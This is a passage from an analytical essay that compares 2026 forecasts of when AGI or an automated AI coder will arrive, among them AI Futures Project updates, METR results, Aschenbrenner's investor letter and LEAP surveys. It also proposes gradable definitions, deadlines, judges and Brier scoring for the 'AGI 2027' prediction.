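Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead therefore added two other methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One extrapolates the leading AI developer's revenue to the level they would expect if that developer had an automated coder. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2 and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. He assumed that the extra speed, or uplift minus one, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028 counting from August 2026. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, close to what surveys of Anthropic employees imply, the date would be November 2027.

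The starting value is very uncertain, though. One METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR considered this too low because programmers who expected a lot of help from AI were less willing to take part. In April, Anthropic's employees estimated their uplift at about 4, but people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them.

After combining all three methods and adding their own judgment, the authors gave these dates for an automated coder:

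| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early dates are five months apart, while the late ones differ by forty years. All three thought AI might automate coding in 2027, but they disagreed much more about how long it could take if something went wrong. Lifland, for example, moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

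These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a government limit on AI development could delay an automated coder without proving the forecasts wrong. The project did not state this assumption explicitly until August, and its authors had not all interpreted the earlier forecasts the same way.

#### Grading AI 2027

The project also checks its scenario against events by calculating, for each numerical prediction, how fast reality has moved compared with the scenario. A value of 100% means exactly on schedule. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall figure at about 65%. By July it had risen to about 75%, and in August the project gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures it included.

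Individual results differ widely from the average. The scenario predicted that AI would improve from 72% to 85% on a test of software repairs by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The project also found that most of the scenario's descriptions of events in 2025 were accurate, although the authors are judging their own work, as Benaich does with his scorecard.

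An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates depend on events happening in the scenario's order and on the ratio of actual to predicted pace staying constant, but that ratio has already changed noticeably within a year.

#### The November update

The largest revision followed METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's own contribution had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. This contribution was five months ahead of the scenario.

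On 10 November, all six authors forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. AI reaches this level when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the six, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

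They also gave a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" would arrive before 2028. The project defines AGI this way, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Of the events for which forecasters gave dates in 2026, this is probably the closest to Benaich's 2025 definition. Because the range includes values above and below 50%, the forecast leaves open whether AGI in 2027 is more likely than not.

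Several simple extrapolations gave dates for the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One of them assumed no further acceleration and still gave a date in 2027. The forecasters' existing model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate.

That last result deserves caution because, before November, even Kokotajlo's version of the model put the chance of such a large acceleration by that month below 4%. The new median therefore comes from futures that had been very unlikely under the model, and the authors had not worked out why it had been so wrong. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the post might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

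The forecast also depends heavily on METR's report, which the forecasters call their biggest single source of evidence. If Anthropic's speedup was mostly a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suspects, there is less reason for the new dates. This would affect the extrapolation without further acceleration less, since it requires only that the recent pace continue.

### Investors, AI companies and commentators

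Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness. In a letter to its investors dated 24 November, he forecast superintelligence in 2028, but journalists describe his confidence differently. In *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, Dina (2026) writes that he told investors it will arrive that year. In *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, 晓静 (2026) reports for the Chinese outlet Tencent Tech that it may arrive then. In *AI Is Now Building Itself*, Faisal (2026) writes that Aschenbrenner considers 2028 plausible and stresses that the timing is highly uncertain.

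The etnet story has much the same problem. Faisal's version is probably the safest, because a reporter is more likely to drop a caution from a long letter than to invent one. If the letter contains that caution, "superintelligence will arrive in 2028" overstates the forecast, even though the year is correct.

Aschenbrenner argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development. He estimates that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before, and that overall progress is 1.5 to 2 times as fast. His fund's model predicts that 2027 will bring about three years of progress at the 2024 pace, with a range from two to six years. He expects Claude to fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November. From 2028, he expects AI and robots to help build chips and data centers too.

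His evidence includes figures on how much work AI agents do. At Anthropic, they work 19 hours for every hour that a human researcher works. At OpenAI, they do about eight working days for every human working day, up from 0.7 in May 2025. These figures show that the labs use AI heavily, but not how much faster research is going, because an hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's.

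He also argues that investors are the ones making an extreme forecast. By his calculation, the revenue they expect from the leading labs implies that AI will progress in 2027 at only 30–60% of its normal pace. The comparison is interesting because investors lose money when they are wrong. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt AI, so a modest revenue forecast needn't mean that investors expect technical progress to slow.

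Aschenbrenner has a larger and more direct financial stake than Benaich. Anthropic is his fund's biggest private investment, according to 晓静, so he gains if other investors share his view. The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter, though it was up 88.5% for the year through September. The loss came after the fund borrowed to bet on AI shares, which suggests poor risk management but is weak evidence about when AI will match people.

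Aschenbrenner has held roughly this view since at least June 2024, when he predicted AGI by 2027 in his essay *Situational Awareness*. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a review for which Claude did most of the analysis, checked the essay's claims against evidence up to March 2026. The essay's clearest miss was a prediction of $100 billion in annualized AI revenue by mid-2026, when the best figure at the time of the review was $60 billion. Faisal reports that Anthropic alone had reached $81 billion by October, so the revenue prediction seems to have been only months too early.

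Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, called the letter's predictions directionally correct, but that doesn't commit him to 2028 or any other date. By the time Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, which means before the spring of 2030. OpenAI's target of March 2028 for a fully automated AI researcher is more precise, but it is a goal for one kind of work and not a forecast of AGI.

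Anthropic made a bolder forecast, expecting "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns this into a more precise prediction and gives it a chance of about 6%. The author wrote it before METR's report and may well give a higher number now. The early 2027 deadline is also months before Benaich's, so even the old estimate is compatible with a noticeably higher chance by the end of 2027.

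Reactions outside the labs in November were mixed. Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly below 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slows development. He also worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. According to Mowshowitz, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

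Gary Marcus remains sceptical. In September 2026 he objected to Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived, but his objection was about whether AGI existed then, so it doesn't provide an alternative date. Someone could agree with him and still expect AGI fifteen months later.

### The forecasts side by side

The table leaves out the older forecasts. Where a forecaster revised a date during the year, it shows each version.

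| Forecaster | Made in 2026 | Event | Date or probability | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benaich | October | AGI, with no definition in the forecast | 2027, without a probability | Judgment about the speed of progress |
| LEAP experts | April–May | Most of the panel agrees that AI on sale outperforms top-tenth professionals in every desk occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | Survey |
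| LEAP superforecasters | April–May | Same as for the experts | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | Survey |
| Metaculus | February | Weakly general AI | February 2028 | Combined public forecasts |
| Metaculus | February | General AI, including a robot's assembly of a model car | July 2033 | Combined public forecasts |
| Kokotajlo | April | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Mainly task length |
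| Lifland | April | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 | Mainly task length |
| Kokotajlo | August | Automated coder | Median November 2027 | Task length, uplift, revenue and judgment |
| Halstead | August | Automated coder | Median January 2029 | Same as Kokotajlo's |
| Lifland | August | Automated coder | Median January 2030 | Same as Kokotajlo's |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Several extrapolations and a filtered model |
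| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | Same as for the superhuman researcher |
| Mowshowitz | November | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Judgment |
| Patel | November | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Judgment |
| Aschenbrenner | November | Superintelligence | 2028, with highly uncertain timing | Extrapolation of AI's help with research |

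The November forecasts in the table are not independent support for Benaich's date. Lifland's group, Mowshowitz and Aschenbrenner all used the same METR report, so a mistake in it would affect all three. They also share many sources and assumptions, and read each other's work.

### Where the gap of more than twenty years comes from

Benaich's date and the LEAP experts' median are 23 years apart. Comparing people who forecast a similar event at about the same time is the best way to see how much of that gap comes from the definitions. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI at the level of top experts was December 2030, and Lifland's was January 2035. In April, both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033.

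LEAP surveyed its experts a few weeks later and got 2050. That was already about 21 years later than Kokotajlo's date and 17 years later than Lifland's, before METR's report and "AGI 2027". A stricter standard of ability can't explain LEAP's later date, because Kokotajlo and Lifland's standard, matching top experts at virtually everything, is at least as hard as LEAP's, outperforming the 90th percentile on 90% of tasks.

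LEAP's other requirements could explain some of the gap. Its AGI has to be on sale at a limited price, and most of the panel has to agree that it exists. LEAP's members could also allow for regulation or a deliberate pause, while the AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume neither. Even if these differences accounted for five years of the gap, which seems generous for a technology that companies are eager to sell, the forecasters would still differ by 12 to 16 years about how fast AI will improve.

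Definitions matter more in other comparisons. An automated coder could arrive years before AI that matches experts in every field. In January, Lifland's median forecast for the coder was early 2032, three years before his median for the broader milestone. Comparing his 2030 date for an automated coder with LEAP's 2050 date for AGI would therefore exaggerate the disagreement.

The survey date probably accounts for a few more years of the difference. Lifland's median for top-expert AI was around mid-2033 in April, and by November all six authors gave it at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. His median must have moved much earlier, perhaps by several years. Kokotajlo started with an earlier median, so his can't have moved as much.

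Individual forecasts can go out of date even faster. In January 2026, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The record was then about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours. That estimate had a wide confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra already considered her forecast much too conservative.

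LEAP's members were similarly surprised. In 2025, the panel's more doubtful experts gave AI about a 30% chance by 2040 of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

A new LEAP survey would therefore probably give an earlier date for AGI, but the panel's past answers suggest that the date wouldn't move by decades. LEAP asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how large an effect AI would have by 2040. On its scale, 8 means the technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 means the technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

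If definitions account for up to five of the 23 years and the survey date for another two to four, at least 14 years of real disagreement about pace remain. These are rough estimates, and the causes overlap, since a forecaster who expects faster progress also expects less delay between a lab's first success and a product on sale. But definitions and the survey date would have to account for many more years than this to explain most of the gap.

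Forecasts also differ on a single test, where definitions can't be the reason. LEAP's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings. At Kokotajlo's four months per doubling, that would happen in the autumn of 2026, and at Lifland's 4.5 months, a few weeks later.

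The same survey's forecast for the end of 2026 was also too cautious. The median expert expected the best 80% horizon to be 3.4 hours by December, and the May result had almost reached that with more than seven months to go. This supports the forecasters who expected faster progress on software, but they won't necessarily be right about other kinds of work. LEAP's definition covers every desk occupation, and companies have taken decades to adopt earlier technologies, so economists have reasons for caution that coding test results don't remove.

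Forecasters who expect earlier dates also still disagree with each other. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and definitions, yet their August median dates for an automated coder were more than two years apart. In the online discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader pointed out that their forecasts had not come closer together as the dates approached. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

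Kokotajlo's own median for AGI moved from 2027 in January 2025 to December 2030 a year later, then back toward 2027 during 2026. He made each change openly and gave his reasons, as a good forecaster should. But since a full-time forecaster's median moved three years within twelve months and then most of the way back, an unexplained "2027" from anyone is best read as 2027 give or take several years.

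## How to grade the forecast when 2027 ends

In November 2026, Lee argued on the Korean site Prism Agenda that nobody will be able to grade "AGI 2027" because it contains no condition to check. Lee expects that when the year ends, some people will say AGI is already here and others will say it is still far off, and neither side will be able to prove the other wrong. Lee prefers Benaich's failed forecast about AI shopping agents, because readers still learned from it that agents had begun to buy things, but only on a small scale.

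In a list of predictions for 2026, Marcus wrote that "We won’t get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)", the opposite of Benaich's forecast for 2027. Unless the two agree on a definition of AGI, both can claim to have been right.

Lee's criticism goes slightly too far. If AI did nearly every desk job better than people by December 2027, hardly anyone would deny that Benaich was right. Less extreme results are more likely, and they would be harder to grade. For example, AI might do most freelance projects well but be unable to learn on the job.

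One of Lee's two replies to the criticism is that the line may be more a declaration than a measurement. But if Benaich grades it, it will count towards his hit rate, so he should either treat it like the other eight forecasts or leave it out of the total.

The answer depends largely on the definition. A strict one like LEAP's puts AGI decades away, while a loose one lets people say that it has already arrived. It would therefore be better to write down several definitions now and give each its own probability. Leaving the definition blank might seem more honest, but it only postpones the choice until the result is known, when the temptation to choose a convenient definition is greatest.

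Anyone grading the forecast has to settle the definition first, then the deadline, what evidence counts and who will judge, and finally write down a probability.

### The definition

The best default is the definition on Benaich's 2025 slide, because he published it before he made the forecast. He could remove any doubt by confirming or replacing it now. The longer he waits, the more he will know about the models of 2027, and the more easily he could choose, even unintentionally, a definition that they meet.

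An early definition doesn't help much if it is loose. Forrester wrote down its criteria in August 2025, more than a year before declaring that AGI had arrived. The criteria require software that pursues goals across different fields by learning new skills, working with people and machines, and building its own tools. They don't specify how well the software must do any of this, so a fairly weak system can qualify.

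The choice of definition can reverse the answer, even when both questions are carefully written. In October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus had a median of 3 September 2027 for "weakly general" AI and 8 November 2030 for "general" AI. Both dates had moved earlier since February. The forecasters therefore considered AGI by the end of 2027 more likely than not under the first definition, but gave it less than a 25% chance under the second, for which the probability didn't reach 25% until late March 2028.

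Precise criteria can also be too weak, because a system could pass every test on a list and still lack something the list's author forgot to include. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a market called *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* It depends on whether its creator would feel comfortable using the term AGI for the system that settles the stricter Metaculus question. Traders gave a 76% chance that the question would prove too weak, but the market is tiny, so the number means little.

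### The deadline

The State of AI Report's forecasts cover the twelve months ending on 8 October 2027, but the year named in the line ends on 31 December.

Benaich's past practice suggests he will grade "AGI 2027" in October 2027, with twelve weeks of the year left. His *Full Reference for LLMs*, a page written for AI systems to read, gave October 2026 as the month in which his 2025 forecasts would resolve. Grading in October 2027 would leave out almost a fifth of the time between the forecast and the end of the year, and AI could make a lot of progress in those weeks.

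He has graded forecasts too early before. In 2023, he predicted that a generative AI media company would be investigated over misuse during the 2024 US election campaign. He marked this as a partial hit on the State of AI Report scorecard, commenting "Not yet, but there's still time." He made a similar comment ("let's give it another year") about a forecast from the same edition that a training run would cost over $1 billion, but marked that one as a miss. He may have graded them differently because the election hadn't happened yet. Likewise, "AGI 2027" could get a partial hit in October 2027 only because the year isn't over.

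The simplest solution is to leave the forecast open in the 2027 edition and grade it early in 2028.

Grading the forecast also requires deciding what must happen by the deadline. A lab could finish a system in December 2027 and keep it private until March. The stricter Metaculus question avoids this problem by using the date when someone first describes the system publicly. For "AGI 2027", a reasonable rule would be to require public release by 31 December and allow six more months for testing.

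The terms should also cover early arrival. Testers might decide in 2028 that a model released in September 2026 was already AGI. That shouldn't count as a correct forecast, so the terms should require a system released after 8 October 2026.

### The evidence that counts

Company announcements are the easiest evidence to find and the least reliable. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as the start of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here. Jensen Huang's post followed three days later. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, test or threshold.

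Both also had something to sell. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang linked the achievement to training on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, which his company makes. It was his second such announcement of the year. Keegan describes in *Jensen Huang* a podcast in which the host, Lex Fridman, asked him when AI would be able to start, grow and run a successful technology company. Huang answered, "I think it's now," and then hedged.

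Some betting markets nevertheless depend on announcements, because it is much easier to check what a company has said than what its AI can do. For example, Metaculus asked "Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?", and the question resolved as "No".

The prediction market Kalshi has the most careful wording. The rules in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* require a company to announce officially and explicitly that it has achieved AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't qualify, and the rules list the news outlets and official filings that can confirm the announcement. On a strict reading, none of the September statements would qualify. "AGI era" is not an explicit claim that OpenAI has achieved AGI, Brockman gave a personal opinion, and Huang was talking about another company's model.

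Traders put the chance of a qualifying announcement before 2029 at 64%. The chance of AGI itself by then could be higher or lower, because a company might announce AGI that it doesn't have, or build AGI and avoid the word.

Test scores are better evidence, but they depend on how the testers set up the test. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI agent explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal without written instructions. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting a model to the test and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. If the threshold for AGI were 90%, the model would have passed or failed depending on the software.

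The grade also depends on how the results are combined. When the AI Futures Project compared its scenario with real progress in 2025, progress was 58–66% of the predicted pace when averaged by category, 75% when averaged over individual predictions, and 84% for the median prediction. The project explained why it preferred the lower figures, but a forecaster who hadn't chosen a method beforehand could have picked the most flattering one.

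### The judge

Even when the evidence is clear, a forecast is hard to grade if people disagree about what a word means. The rapper Cardi B appeared in the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026, in front of a huge television audience. Cohen (2026) reports that two large prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, struggled to decide whether she had "performed" and settled the question differently. At least one Kalshi trader complained to the US regulator. The meaning of "AGI" is likely to be at least as hard to agree on.

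Existing questions about AGI handle disputes in several ways, all with weaknesses. Manifold has a copy of the rules for the stricter Metaculus question, which can resolve in any of three ways, whichever comes first:

1. Someone demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria.
2. The developers make a confident and credible statement that their system can meet them.
3. A committee decides by majority vote. Its members are the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses.

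The second route also relies on the developer's word, although the word "credible" gives the judge some room to reject it. The third guarantees a decision, but one person chooses the whole committee.

Polymarket had a market on whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* notes that the market's rules rely on multiple sources, with no way to break a tie between them. Disputes go to UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote on the result.

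Another market, Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, left the decision to agreement among "industry experts". One trader rejected this, saying such experts are biased. The rules also didn't say who the experts were or how many had to agree.

An outside institution can be a good judge, but only while it still exists. The easier Metaculus question requires AI to pass a conversation test equivalent to the one for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* explains that the organizers drastically changed the contest's format in 2019, the last time they ran it. A judge would therefore have to reconstruct the test from archived rules. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) depended on the prize itself and was resolved as "Ambiguous".

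Benaich will judge "AGI 2027" unless he asks someone else to. It would be fairer if he chose one judge, a sceptic such as Marcus chose another, and those two judges chose a third. The panel should be free to declare the forecast void if the evidence it needs doesn't exist.

### Three gradable versions

The versions in the table, which run from lenient to strict, are illustrations, and Benaich hasn't endorsed any of them. For each, the system must be released between 8 October 2026 and 31 December 2027, and the results must be public by 30 June 2028.

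| Version | Hit | Partial | Miss | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: AI can do most freelance projects | One system succeeds on at least 50% of Remote Labor Index projects | 45% to just under 50% | Below 45% | Results published by the index's creators |
| Middle: AI has nearly all the abilities of a well-educated adult | At least 90% in total on the ten-ability test, with at least 5 points out of 10 for every ability | At least 80% in total, without meeting both conditions for a hit | Below 80% | Scores published by Hendrycks and colleagues |
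| Strict: AI outperforms leading professionals at desk work | More than 50% of LEAP's experts agree that a system meets the panel's definition of AGI | 25% to 50% agree | Fewer than 25% agree | A LEAP survey in the first half of 2028 |

The lenient version may be too easy to meet. If progress continued at the pace of the year to November 2026, the best model would pass 50% by about February 2027. That result would confirm that AI can do a lot of paid work, but many people would refuse to call the model AGI.

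The middle version is easier to meet than the definition from Hendrycks's group, but it sets a minimum for every ability, so a system with no long-term memory would fail. The strict version is the closest to Benaich's 2025 slide, though it isn't the same.

The last two versions also depend on Hendrycks's group testing new models and on LEAP repeating its question. If either doesn't, the version that relies on it is void.

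Suppose the best system at the end of 2027 succeeds on 78% of the freelance projects. It scores 86% on the ten-ability test but gets only 3 points for storing new memories, and 15% of LEAP's experts think it is AGI. The forecast would then be a hit under the lenient version, a partial hit under the middle one and a miss under the strict one. The grade depends on the definition, as Lee warned, but readers could still see what AI had achieved, and Benaich couldn't choose the version after seeing the results.

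### The probability and the Brier score

A grade of hit or miss treats a cautious forecast and a confident one alike. The Brier score corrects this by measuring the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible result.

| Stated probability of AGI | Score if AGI arrives | Score if it doesn't |
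|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| 50% | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

A forecast of 50% gets the same score whether or not the event happens. Forecasting 90% can earn a much better score, but if the event doesn't happen, the score is more than three times as bad as the score for 50%.

The squaring also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* but states *p* should expect a score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. For example, a forecaster who privately thinks AGI has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.57 by announcing 90% to attract attention.

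"AGI 2027" can't be given a Brier score because it doesn't include a probability. A miss would score 1 if Benaich was certain, 0.36 if he meant 60%, and 0.04 if he meant 20%. Unless he states a probability before the result is known, he could later pick whichever one suits him.

Readers' votes on the scorecard can't supply a probability, although Benaich calls the result a "live crowd forecast". If every voter thought AGI had a 60% chance and therefore voted yes, the tally would be 100% yes.

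A forecaster can give each of the three gradable versions a probability. The formula can't score a partial hit, so the terms must include a rule for one in advance. The simplest rule is to count it as the event not happening. Suppose a forecaster gives the lenient version 90%, the middle one 40% and the strict one 5%. With the invented results above, the scores are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.0025, an average of about 0.06. Someone who gave all three versions 50% would average 0.25, and someone who gave all three 90% would average 0.54.
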